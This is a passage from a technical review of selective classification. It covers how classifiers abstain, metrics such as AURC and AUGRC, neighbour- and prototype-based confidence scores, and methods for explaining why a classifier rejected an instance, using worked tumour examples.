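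Correcting each class separately would change the order in this example, which may help to explain a result that seems to contradict Rabanser and Papernot. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions. Abstention improved performance less on conditions where the model was worse calibrated for the patients who had them, and sometimes it made performance worse. This is a correlation. The paper attributes the poor calibration to the rarity of those patients, which could also harm the ranking. Poor calibration of a rare class is therefore a useful warning, but applying the same correction to every score would not remove the problem.

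A well-calibrated classifier can still do poorly at ordering cases by confidence. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) compared several networks on images of cervical cells. The network with the lowest calibration error on its worst class had the worst curve of error against coverage.

### The area under the risk–coverage curve

The most common single-number summary of the whole curve is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, which is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. For the ten tumours, the ten selective risks are

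0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.167, 0.143, 0.25, 0.222, 0.3

and their mean is 0.128. The ideal order gives 0.065, and random order gives 0.3 on average. Subtracting the ideal area from the actual one gives 0.063, the average gap from earlier, which researchers call the excess AURC.

Papers compute the area differently, so the same predictions can give slightly different values. *ShiftGuard* (2026) takes the mean, as above. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the range they cover, which would give 0.126 for the ten tumours. It also warns that pooling the predictions of several separately calibrated models can give a noticeably different area from averaging the areas of the individual models. Comparisons between papers are therefore less reliable than comparisons within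 one paper.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. An error on the most confident prediction counts at every coverage level, and at low coverage it is one of very few predictions counted. Among ten predictions ranked from most to least confident, moving an error from tenth place to ninth adds 0.011 to AURC, while moving it from second to first adds 0.1.

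Zhou and colleagues derived the exact weight of an error for a very large set of instances. The weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of instances with lower confidence. It is 0.69 for an error at median confidence and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile, and it has no upper limit.

Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all instances that the classifier accepts and labels wrongly. In the example, one error among seven accepted tumours gives a selective risk of 14% but a generalised risk of 10%, because there are ten tumours in all. The area under the new curve, the AUGRC, is the average generalised risk. Each place that an error moves up the confidence ranking now adds the same amount to the area, 0.01 in a set of ten.

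For the ten tumours, the generalised risks are

0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3

Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero at zero coverage, gives an area of 0.085. Traub and colleagues' formula gives the same result:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The seven right and three wrong labels form 21 pairs, and 4 of them are in the wrong order, so 1 − AUROC is 4/21. This makes the first term 0.04, and the second is 0.045. The second term is the area the errors would produce even in an ideal order, so the first term is the area added by bad ordering.

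The next table compares four invented sets of ten predictions, again sorted from most to least confident.

| Order | Accuracy | Pairs in the wrong order | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R R R R R W W W | 70% | 0 of 21 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| R R R R W R R W R W | 70% | 4 of 21 | 0.128 | 0.085 |
| W R R R R R R R W W | 70% | 7 of 21 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| R R W R W R W R W R | 60% | 10 of 24 | 0.296 | 0.180 |

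The last classifier is less accurate than the third and ranks its predictions less well, yet it has the better AURC. This is because the third classifier's top-ranked prediction is wrong, and that one error outweighs its advantages in accuracy and ranking. The third classifier has the better AUGRC.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC favoured a score based on dropout over one from Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network to abstain, even though the Deep Gamblers score came with higher accuracy and better ordering. A few very confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused this result. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set.

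### Does the choice of measure matter?

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, including camera-trap photos of animals, tissue slides and house numbers. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the six datasets. Rankings under both metrics were stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance in the test data is unlikely to explain the changes.

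Some of the changes were large, such as the Deep Gamblers score's rise from eighth place to third on CIFAR-10. But on the original test sets, without resampling, the same three scores led in the same order on three of the six datasets. Many scores were also nearly tied, so a score could change places without being much better or worse. On the house-number dataset, eight of the 13 had an AUGRC within 2% of the best. The benchmark shows that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first, though that method's lead may be tiny.

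AUGRC is easier to interpret than AURC, but not always more relevant. A hospital that lets a classifier label only the tenth of scans it is most confident about should worry a great deal about errors among those scans, and AURC gives such errors more weight. Both measures also average over coverage levels that the hospital may never use. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to a relevant range of coverage when the application rules out other levels.

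*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) adds that AUGRC can't independently confirm an AUROC ranking of two confidence scores from the same classifier, because their accuracy is equal and the two metrics therefore rank them identically. In one of the paper's tests, one score did better on area under the curve and the other did better at a single operating point, but the evidence was too weak to settle which was better.

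### What to ask of a published coverage figure

Suppose a paper reports that a classifier labels 80% of tumours, abstains on the rest, and gets 5% of its labels wrong. How good this is depends on its error rate when it labels every tumour. If that rate is also 5%, choosing 80% of the tumours at random would do as well. If it is 10%, an ideal confidence score would leave no errors at 80% coverage. If it is 24%, no confidence score could achieve an error rate below 5% at that coverage.

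Results also depend on which data were used to choose the threshold. Trying many thresholds on the test set and reporting the best one will probably overstate the result. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), which studies programs that turn questions into database queries, chose its thresholds on half of the questions and measured coverage and error on the other half. With a target error of 30%, the system answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, also states the maximum allowed probability that the error exceeds its limit. Without that number, a reader can't tell a guarantee from a good result on one test set.

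A result at one coverage level may not hold at another. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can have a good area because it is best between 50% and 70% coverage, yet be worse than its rival at 80%. A hospital with enough radiologists to check a fifth of its scans needs the result at 80%. *ShiftGuard* reports the error at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside the area, so readers can look up the level they need.

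Finally, the reader should look for coverage and error for each class, because a classifier can have a low overall error rate and still abstain on most malignant tumours.

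## Can similarity to past cases tell a classifier when to abstain?

A classifier can use similarity to past cases to decide when to abstain, and on small tabular datasets this has worked better than using the classifier's own confidence. On images, the softmax probability of a good network usually identifies errors better than distance to past cases does. Combining the two can help, mostly when new images differ from the training set. Using past cases for both explanation and abstention also creates a conflict, because the few cases a person can read give a poor confidence score.

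### Counting the neighbours that agree

The oldest method uses the vote share as its confidence score. *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option* (Hellman, 1970) examines a rule that finds the k nearest neighbours, gives a label if at least k′ of them share it, and otherwise abstains. With k = 5 and k′ = 4, this is the 0.8 vote-share threshold that caught tumour B in the opening example but missed tumour C.

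Hellman showed that the rule's error rate has a limit that depends on the Bayes error, which is the error rate of someone who knows the true probabilities and always picks the most likely class. Researchers already knew that, given enough past cases, copying the label of the single nearest neighbour has an error rate at most twice the Bayes error.

The number of neighbours matters a great deal. Suppose half of a hospital's tumours lie in a region of the embedding where 95% are malignant, and the other half in a region where 70% are. If every tumour's neighbours come from its own region, the binomial distribution gives these results:

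| k | k′ | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 76.8% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| 25 | 21 | 54.2% | 7.1% |

A classifier that knew which region each tumour came from could label only the first half and be wrong 5% of the time. Requiring five neighbours to agree does much worse, because five neighbours from the 70% region all agree by chance about one time in six. With 25 neighbours, the classifier labels more tumours and makes fewer mistakes, since a larger sample separates the two regions more reliably. But a doctor who would look at five scans may not look at 25. In a real collection, the extra neighbours are also farther away and may be less relevant to the instance.

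### Comparing the distances to two classes

Hellman's count ignores how far away the neighbours are. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that uses only distances:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest past case. The program can first discard the past cases in the sparsest regions of each class, so that a stray example has less influence. The only classifier output the score uses is the predicted label, so it works even if the developer can't see inside the classifier.

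Suppose a classifier calls tumour B malignant. The nearest malignant case is 1.2 away and the nearest benign case is 0.5 away, so the trust score is 0.5 / 1.2, or 0.42. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and under certain assumptions about the classes, a high enough score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible rule, and a low enough score means that it disagrees. The theorem therefore guarantees that the score detects labels that are unreasonable given the data, but not that it detects errors, because even the best possible rule is often wrong where the classes overlap.

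On five small public datasets, the trust score identified right and wrong labels more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. This held for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On a dataset of digits, the advantage shrank as the network became more accurate.

On larger image collections, the trust score helped less. It gave little or no improvement over the network's confidence on MNIST, SVHN (photos of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, and Jiang and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Using different layers of the network made little difference. The researchers suggest that the score works less well when the data have many dimensions. High accuracy might also explain the result on MNIST, where the network was right 99% of the time, but not the one on CIFAR-100, where it was wrong on 30% of the pictures.

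### Relative similarity

A similar comparison works for classifiers that store only a few prototypes. In learning vector quantization, training moves the prototypes around, and an instance gets the label of the nearest one. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, give this formula for a score called relative similarity:

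relative similarity = (d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺)

Here d⁺ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype, and d⁻ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype with a different label. Suppose two prototypes lie on a line, benign at 0 and malignant at 1, and the classifier abstains when the score is below 0.6.

| Position of the instance | d⁺ | d⁻ | Relative similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
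| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.88 | Benign |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Abstain |
| −3 | 9 | 16 | 0.28 | Abstain |

A single threshold makes the classifier abstain on both the ambiguous instance at 0.5 and the unfamiliar one at −3. The score is zero halfway between the prototypes because the two distances are equal. It also falls towards zero far from both prototypes, because the gap between them becomes small compared with the distance to either. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier labels only instances between −1 and 1/3 or between 2/3 and 2.

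Because one number covers both problems, the score alone can't show why the classifier abstained. An instance at 3/7, between the prototypes, also scores 0.28. What counts as far away depends on how far apart the prototypes are. If they were at 0 and 100, an instance at −30 would score 0.90 and get a label, even if every past case lay between 0 and 100.

Relative similarity is closely related to the trust score. If t is the ratio of the two unsquared distances, relative similarity equals (t² − 1) / (t² + 1), which increases with t. At 0.2, for example, t is 4 and relative similarity is 15/17, or about 0.88. The two scores therefore rank instances identically when the trust score uses the same prototypes and the classifier always picks the nearest one.

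In *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization* (2014), Fischer, Hammer and Wersing tested relative similarity on four public datasets and an artificial one with two overlapping clusters. They generated the artificial data themselves, so they could also apply Chow's rule with the true probabilities. Relative similarity gave nearly the same curve of accuracy against coverage as this ideal rule.

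Plain distance to the nearest prototype did poorly on every dataset. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the data contained more ambiguous instances than unfamiliar ones, and a distance threshold catches only the unfamiliar ones. Combining a threshold on distance to the class boundary with one on distance to the nearest prototype did best almost everywhere. But they found the best pair of thresholds by trying every combination, which probably overstates its performance. Relative similarity was noticeably worse with some models on the two smallest datasets, which had 215 and 306 instances.

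### Neighbours at every layer of a network

A deep network has many layers, and an instance may have different neighbours in each. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used all of them. Their method keeps an ordinary trained network but replaces its final decision with the following steps:

1. The program runs the instance through the network and records the output of every layer.
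2. At each layer, it finds the k training examples with the most similar outputs and notes their labels. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
3. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
4. It compares this count with the counts for held-out examples under their true labels, and computes the share of those examples with at least as many disagreeing neighbours.
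5. It picks the label with the largest share.

The comparison in step 4 comes from conformal prediction. It helps a person interpret the raw count, since 20 disagreeing neighbours might be normal for one task and alarming for another.

The method then reports two numbers. Credibility is the largest share, the one that belongs to the predicted label. Confidence is one minus the second-largest share. An invented example with a three-layer network, and therefore 225 neighbours, shows how the two can differ:

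| | Malignant neighbours | Benign neighbours | Share for "malignant" | Share for "benign" | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tumour | 205 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar tumour | 130 | 95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The program labels both tumours "malignant" with high confidence because "benign" fits both badly. For the second tumour, "malignant" fits almost as badly, which lowers the label's credibility but not its confidence. A classifier that abstained on low confidence would label both tumours, while one that abstained on low credibility would withhold the second label. Papernot and McDaniel found that confidence was high on most inputs, so they concentrated on credibility.

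Credibility still depends on a count of neighbours and ignores their distance. If all 225 neighbours of an unfamiliar tumour were malignant, its credibility would be 1. The method can flag an unfamiliar tumour only if its neighbours at some layers belong to other classes.

Replacing the network's final decision hardly changed accuracy. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors labelled 99.1% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the plain network. It scored 90.9% against 90.6% on SVHN house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on German traffic signs.

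Papernot and McDaniel also gave the classifiers inputs from outside the training distribution. Some came from another dataset, and others were test pictures rotated by 45 degrees.

| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Average credibility | Average softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
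| SVHN house numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Low credibility is the right response to these inputs, but the averages don't prove that credibility separates them from familiar inputs better than softmax does. The two numbers are on different scales, and credibility is often low for familiar inputs too. In Sitawarin and Wagner's reimplementation (*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, 2019), ordinary MNIST digits had an average credibility of only 66%. Requiring a credibility of at least 0.1 lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 91.2%, apparently because withheld labels counted as errors. That is a lot of coverage to lose on a task where the classifier makes about one mistake in a hundred. Sitawarin and Wagner also cut the method's accuracy to 17.4% by making small changes to the digits designed to fool it.

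Agreement among past cases can also expose labelling errors in a dataset. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for pictures where the method gave one label with high credibility but the dataset recorded another. Many of the examples they show from MNIST and SVHN were plainly mislabelled, such as a 4 recorded as a 9, and others were ambiguous.

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to explain a prediction. A widely used image network labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball". The ten training pictures nearest to it showed basketball players, seven black and three white, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket", and the neighbours all showed white tennis players against green backgrounds. An earlier study had presented the basketball label as evidence of racial bias, but the neighbours suggested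 that the ball also played a part.

These ten pictures came from the last hidden layer and only from the class the network had predicted, so they could not have shown any disagreement. Credibility, by contrast, depends on 75 neighbours of any class at every layer. Someone looking at the ten basketball players would learn something about the label, but not whether the classifier should have withheld it.

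### Learning which past cases to use

Arık and Pfister (2019), in *ProtoAttend*, built a network that uses attention to learn how much weight to give each past case. Attention is a technique in which a network computes how much each item contributes to a result. An encoder turns every input into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of the instance being classified with the key of each past case, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values of the past cases using these weights, and a final layer turns the average into a label.

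The confidence score is the total weight on past cases whose label matches the predicted one. If three cases have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two are malignant, a prediction of "malignant" has a confidence of 0.8. This is Hellman's vote with learned instead of equal weights.

The past cases must be good substitutes for the instance, so the network learns to produce the right label from the instance's own value, from the weighted average of the past cases, and from an equal mixture of the two. Arık and Pfister also trained a network on the instance's own value alone, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. It labelled 94.3% of test pictures correctly from their own values but only 13.1% from the past cases, because nothing had trained it to weight the cases sensibly. When they trained the network on all three, both figures were about 94.4%.

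On MNIST, abstaining on 0.45% of the digits reduced the error rate to 0.21%. On DBpedia, a set of short encyclopaedia entries to sort into 14 categories such as company, athlete and film, abstaining on 3% reduced it to 0.91%. Both error rates matched those of leading classifiers that labelled everything.

Arık and Pfister report error rates without abstention of 0.34% on MNIST and 1.80% on DBpedia. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the network would have made about 34 errors. It still made about 21 after withholding 45 labels, so roughly 13 of the withheld labels were wrong. For every 1,000 DBpedia entries, 30 labels were withheld, and about 9 of those were wrong. The score is therefore far better than chance at identifying errors, but with an ideal score, withholding only 34 labels would have removed every MNIST error.

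Arık and Pfister compared ProtoAttend with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on MNIST, and with both the trust score and an ensemble of four networks on CIFAR-10. As the classifiers abstained more often, accuracy rose faster with ProtoAttend than with the other two neighbour-based methods. The ensemble was more accurate than ProtoAttend before any abstention and gained about as much from abstaining, so it remained more accurate.

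ProtoAttend uses only one network, so it takes less compute to run than an ensemble. But training it on CIFAR-10 took 4.45 times as long as training an ordinary network, which is about as long as training the ensemble's four networks. The comparison also left out the plain softmax probability, which later did better than most methods in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues.

### A few cases to read, many cases to count

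Arık and Pfister tried two ways of turning the comparisons into weights. Softmax gives every past case some weight. Sparsemax sets most of the weights to exactly zero, and an extra penalty during training can reduce the number of cases further. The table shows test accuracy and, in brackets, the median number of past cases needed to account for 95% of the weight.

| Dataset | Softmax | Sparsemax | Sparsemax with penalty |
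|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.66% (1,648) | 99.69% (5) | not reported |
| Fashion-MNIST clothes | 94.42% (2,702) | 94.42% (11) | 94.47% (2) |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 91.69% (1,898) | 91.44% (16) | 91.26% (4) |
| DBpedia entries | 98.20% (225) | 97.74% (4) | not reported |
| Census income records | 85.64% (12,419) | 85.58% (67) | 85.41% (7) |

Sparsemax looks like the obvious choice for explanation, because a person can read four encyclopaedia entries but not 225, and the loss of accuracy is always less than half a point.

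Arık and Pfister recommend softmax for abstention. They found that using fewer cases leaves a narrower range of coverage and accuracy to choose from. Every prediction that rests on two cases with the same label has a confidence of 1, so a threshold can't separate these predictions. With hundreds of cases, the score can reflect a small amount of weight on another class. Cases are also less likely to agree by chance when there are more of them, as in the example with 25 neighbours.

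Using very few cases can also make an explanation worse. Arık and Pfister observed that when the network relies on only one or two, it sometimes picks cases that share a telling detail with the instance but do not look much like it. In one of their examples, the network used a single past case for a photograph of a leopard. The coat pattern seemed relevant, but Arık and Pfister did not find the match fully satisfying. The best number for a reader may therefore be closer to five than to one.

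One compromise is to compute the confidence score from all the cases but show only those with the most weight. The cases shown may then account for little of the decision. With softmax on MNIST, the median prediction needed 365 cases to reach half of the total weight, an average of 0.14% each. A doctor could see five malignant scans at the top of the list even if 30% of the weight were on benign ones. Showing the total weight for each class next to the pictures could reduce this risk.

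The compromise is also harder to achieve on difficult tasks. When the network had to classify photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or benign, Arık and Pfister judged the past cases less interpretable on average than those for their other datasets. They suspect this is because the differences between lesions are hard to see and the encoder was not accurate enough. Past cases might therefore be least useful to a doctor who is reviewing an uncertain lesion and most needs help.

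### Comparisons with softmax and ensembles

Recent tests on images mostly favour softmax scores over distance scores. *ShiftGuard* trained a network on CIFAR-10 that labelled 92.9% of test pictures correctly, then used AUROC to compare how well several scores ranked its errors. One score was the distance from a picture's embedding to the average embedding of the predicted class. Another was entropy, which measures how evenly softmax spreads the probability over the classes.

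| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.923 |
| Entropy | 0.923 |
| Softmax probability and entropy | 0.924 |
| Softmax probability, entropy and distance | 0.881 |
| Distance alone | 0.822 |

Adding distance made the combined score worse, even though a combination could ignore an unhelpful signal. This may be because the program learned from 1,000 pictures how to combine the signals, and the network had mislabelled only 76 of them. The program also learned to estimate the probability of an error, which is not quite the same as ranking errors well.

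The difference also affected coverage. With 1,000 labelled pictures for setting a threshold that guaranteed an error rate of at most 5%, the classifier could label 84.8% of the test pictures using entropy and 80.6% using the combination that included distance. With only 250 labelled pictures, no threshold on distance or on that combination could guarantee the 5% limit.

This result comes from one training run on one dataset, and an average embedding is a crude summary of a class. If malignant tumours form two separate clusters, their average may lie between them, far from any real case. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that measure the distance to individual neighbours.

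Shin and Kim (2026), who examined such methods more closely in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, also conclude that embedding-based scores generally do worse than softmax at catching a classifier's errors on familiar kinds of input. Most of these scores were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary photograph of a dog that the network mistakes for a wolf may lie very close to the training pictures of wolves.

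They attribute the poor results of combining distance with softmax to the fact that distance mostly repeats what softmax already measures. Training separates the classes in the embedding, and an ordinary distance largely reflects this separation. Measuring distance within the predicted class instead of the whole training set improved AUROC by 5.6 points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax.

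The CANARY method tries to keep only the part of the distance that adds information. It first removes the 512 directions in which the embeddings of correctly labelled training pictures vary most. For a vision transformer with a 768-dimensional embedding, this leaves 256 dimensions. CANARY then measures the distance in these dimensions from the instance to its hundredth-nearest neighbour in the predicted class.

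The program then puts distance and softmax on the same scale. It replaces each with the share of correctly labelled validation pictures that look no more typical by that measure, and adds the logarithms of the two shares:

score = w · ln(softmax share) + (1 − w) · ln(distance share)

Suppose two scans both have a softmax share of 0.5, so softmax alone would rank them equally, but their distance shares are 0.5 and 0.01. If w is 0.8, the first scores −0.69 and the second −1.48, so the classifier would withhold the second scan's label first.

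Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks with many kinds of altered or unusual pictures. It matched or beat softmax on excess AURC, the average gap from the ideal, in 382 of 385 comparisons. The three losses were within the variation between runs. The gains were largest on naturally unusual pictures, such as drawings of objects that the network had learned from photographs.

The gain also depended on how well softmax already ranked errors on familiar pictures. CANARY added 0.42 points of AUROC to the version of a network whose softmax probability ranked errors worse, and 0.08 to the other version. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found in 2018 that the trust score's advantage shrank as the network improved. A developer with an accurate network and a steady supply of similar pictures would gain little from adding neighbours. A hospital that expects new scanners or different patients has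 more reason to add them.

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) had already combined neighbours with the classifier's own output, training a separate model on both to predict whether a label is trustworthy. CANARY adds a reason to be selective about which distances to use. It also fits only one weight, which leaves less room for the kind of failure seen in *ShiftGuard*.

But CANARY's neighbours would make strange explanations. CANARY finds them after removing the directions that most separate the classes, so they resemble the instance in ways that had little to do with its label. Even within the same network, the past cases that best reveal an error may differ from those that best explain a prediction, so a system that does both well might need two searches.

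Ensembles remain the safest choice for developers who can train several networks. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of ways to measure uncertainty, found no single best method, but ensembles were consistently among the best at ranking errors, detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which examples to label next. In the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, an ensemble always ranked first. But an ensemble does not supply past cases, so a developer who wants to show them would still need a separate search.

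These image results may not hold for language models that retrieve labelled examples before classifying a text. A developer could apply Hellman's rule to such a model by counting how many of the retrieved examples have the label the model chose. But the examples are part of the model's input, so it may copy the most common label among them. Agreement would then be weaker evidence that the label is correct than it is for an image network whose label does not depend on the neighbours.

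## Can a classifier explain why it abstained?

A prototype-based classifier can show whether an instance it abstained on lies between two classes or far from both. Other methods try to identify the measurements or words that led to the abstention, with mixed success. Researchers have so far tested these explanations only by computer, so nobody knows whether they help people decide what to do next.

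The reason for an abstention matters because it affects that decision, as with tumours B and C. In *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification*, Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues (2024) point out that a doctor needs to know whether a patient is on the borderline between healthy and ill or has results unlike the training data, perhaps because of a measurement error that calls for a repeat test.

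Developers also need to know why a classifier abstained. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, imagines a program that recognises dog breeds and was trained only on summer photographs. If it abstains on a dog in the snow, its developers should add winter pictures to the training set. If it abstains on a cat, more pictures of dogs won't help, because the program can only answer with a dog breed.

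Schuster traces the distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar instances back to the early 1990s, and researchers have since given it several names. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection". Schuster points out that a program can detect an unfamiliar instance using only the locations of past cases, but needs their labels too to detect an ambiguous one.

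### Between the classes or far from both

Relative similarity, the score that compares an instance's distances to the nearest prototypes of two classes, is low in both situations. In the earlier example, with a benign prototype at 0 and a malignant one at 1, instances at 3/7 and −3 both scored 0.28, so the score alone doesn't show why the classifier abstained. Brinkrolf and colleagues determine the reason from the instance's position.

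They start with the instances that the classifier accepts. With one prototype per class and a threshold θ, the accepted instances of each class fill a ball. Its two ends lie on the line through the prototypes, at

λ = (θ − 1 ± √(1 − θ²)) / 2θ

where λ is 0 at the class's own prototype and 1 at the other one. With θ at 0.6 the square root is 0.8, so the ends are at −1 and 1/3, and the ball's radius is 2/3. On a line, the ball is just the interval between those two points. The prototype is not at its centre, because the classifier accepts instances farther away on the side that faces away from the other class.

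Brinkrolf and colleagues then define what it means to lie between the classes. Every point on the line between the prototypes should count, and so should every point on the decision boundary that lies between two accepted points. A point that doesn't lie between any two accepted points should not count. The smallest shape without dents that meets these conditions is a double cone, two cones joined at their bases with their tips at the prototypes. Its radius is largest halfway between the prototypes, where it equals the radius of the ball. A rejected instance inside the double cone is borderline, and any other rejected instance is an outlier.

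The table applies this to four instances in a plane, with θ again at 0.6.

| Position along the line | Distance to the side | Relative similarity | Radius of the cone there | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.57 | Borderline |
| −3 | 0 | 0.28 | outside the cone | Outlier |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | Borderline |
| 1/2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 | Outlier |

The last instance is equally far from both prototypes, but it is too far off to the side to count as a mixture of the two classes.

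The reason for abstaining can depend on the threshold θ. Raising θ to 0.85 shrinks the radius of the ball to 0.31, and the cone shrinks with it. The classifier rejects the third instance at either threshold, but at the higher one the instance becomes an outlier, although neither it nor the prototypes have moved. A doctor should therefore not read "outlier" as a fixed fact about the patient.

Brinkrolf and colleagues tested the method on 147 patients with adrenal tumours, using 32 steroid metabolite measurements for each. At low thresholds the classifier rejected only borderline patients, and its accuracy on the remaining patients rose in step with the number rejected. It began rejecting outliers at a threshold of about 0.7. Rejecting the first few outliers raised accuracy further, but rejecting more did not, which suggests that the dataset contains few real outliers.

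They then altered the data of patients whom the classifier had accepted, to see whether the reason given for abstaining matched the alteration. The table shows the percentage of these patients in each group. The classifier still accepted the rest.

| Alteration | Borderline | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A 60–40 blend of two patients from different classes | 82.0 | 0.1 |
| Five measurements swapped in from a patient of the other class | 25.9 | 5.4 |
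| Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in five measurements | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 5 in five measurements | 6.8 | 60.8 |

The classifier correctly labels blends as borderline and large errors as outliers. But moderate noise produced almost twice as many borderline patients as outliers, so a "borderline" label does not rule out a faulty measurement. The classifier also learns how much weight to give each measurement, and an error in one with little weight is less likely to cause an abstention.

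The method handles only two classes so far. With more than two, a user would also want to know which classes the instance lies between.

### The smallest change that would have earned an answer

Knowing that a patient is an outlier doesn't tell a doctor which measurement to repeat. A counterfactual explanation can suggest one, because it states the smallest change to the instance that would have made the classifier answer. Artelt and colleagues proposed using such explanations for abstention. They find the altered instance x′ by solving

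minimise Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

where x is the original instance, the sum runs over its measurements, and r is the confidence score. Adding up the absolute differences favours changes to a few measurements over small changes to all of them.

In the example with two prototypes on a line, the instance at −3 would have to move to −1 to get a label. The instance at 1/2 could move to 1/3 and be called benign, or to 2/3 and be called malignant. These two changes are equally small, so showing only one would suggest a label that has no more evidence behind it than the other.

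Artelt and colleagues tested whether the explanations find the real cause of an abstention. They added noise to a random 30% of the measurements in the test data and kept the instances that the classifier had accepted without the noise but rejected with it. They then counted how many of the noisy measurements each explanation included. The table also shows the average number of measurements the explanations changed in a separate test without added noise. "Distance to boundary" is another confidence score, based on how far an instance lies from the line between the classes.

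| Dataset and number of measurements | Relative similarity: changed | Relative similarity: noisy ones found | Distance to boundary: changed | Distance to boundary: noisy ones found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 13 | 5.7 | 100% | 2.8 | 72% |
| Breast cancer, 30 | 12.7 | 99% | 4.2 | 45% |
| Chromosomal abnormalities, 18 | 4.4 | 98% | 2.1 | 63% |
| Liver fibrosis, 12 | 4.1 | 96% | 1.9 | 62% |

The explanations for relative similarity missed almost nothing, but they were longer. The test favours long lists because it does not penalise an explanation for including measurements unrelated to the abstention. Such lists may be less useful in practice, since a doctor told to recheck 13 of 30 measurements might reasonably recheck all of them.

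Artelt and colleagues also tried explaining an abstention with a past case, the nearest training example that the classifier would have accepted. On the breast cancer data, it differed from the instance in all 30 measurements, so the doctor would have to work out which differences matter. But it is a real patient, whereas the computed counterfactual may combine values that no patient has, because nothing in the optimisation requires it to be plausible. Showing both might be better than showing either alone, though they did not try this.

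Their algorithms work only for prototype classifiers. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) describes a version for any classifier. The program creates many slightly altered copies of the rejected instance and records which ones the classifier accepts. It then fits a small decision tree to the results, and either lists the measurements the tree uses or computes a counterfactual from the tree.

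This wider reach has drawbacks. In the same kind of noise test, with three types of classifier, the lists found between 18% and 58% of the noisy measurements and the counterfactuals between 4% and 50%. The counterfactuals found so few partly because they usually changed only one measurement, so they could not have found them all. The tree can also approximate the classifier poorly. With a nearest-neighbour classifier on the fibrosis data, the tree matched the classifier's decision to reject the instance only 31% of the time.

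### Changes that would have made no difference

A semifactual explanation describes a change after which the classifier would still abstain. *Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) illustrates this with a loan application that a bank turns down. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank would have agreed if the applicant had earned $500 more a month. If the bank would still have refused at that income, saying so would be a semifactual explanation.

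For abstention, their program looks for an altered instance that the classifier still rejects, with a confidence score at least as high as the original's. It favors changes that involve few measurements and are large, since a patient would learn very little from "even if your blood pressure were one point lower." After finding one explanation, it is less likely to reuse the same measurements in the next, so the user gets several different explanations.

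The explanations usually changed just one measurement. Nearly all were valid on the wine data, but on the fibrosis data only 80%, 60% or 40% were valid, depending on the classifier. Artelt and Hammer suspect that their settings did not suit that dataset.

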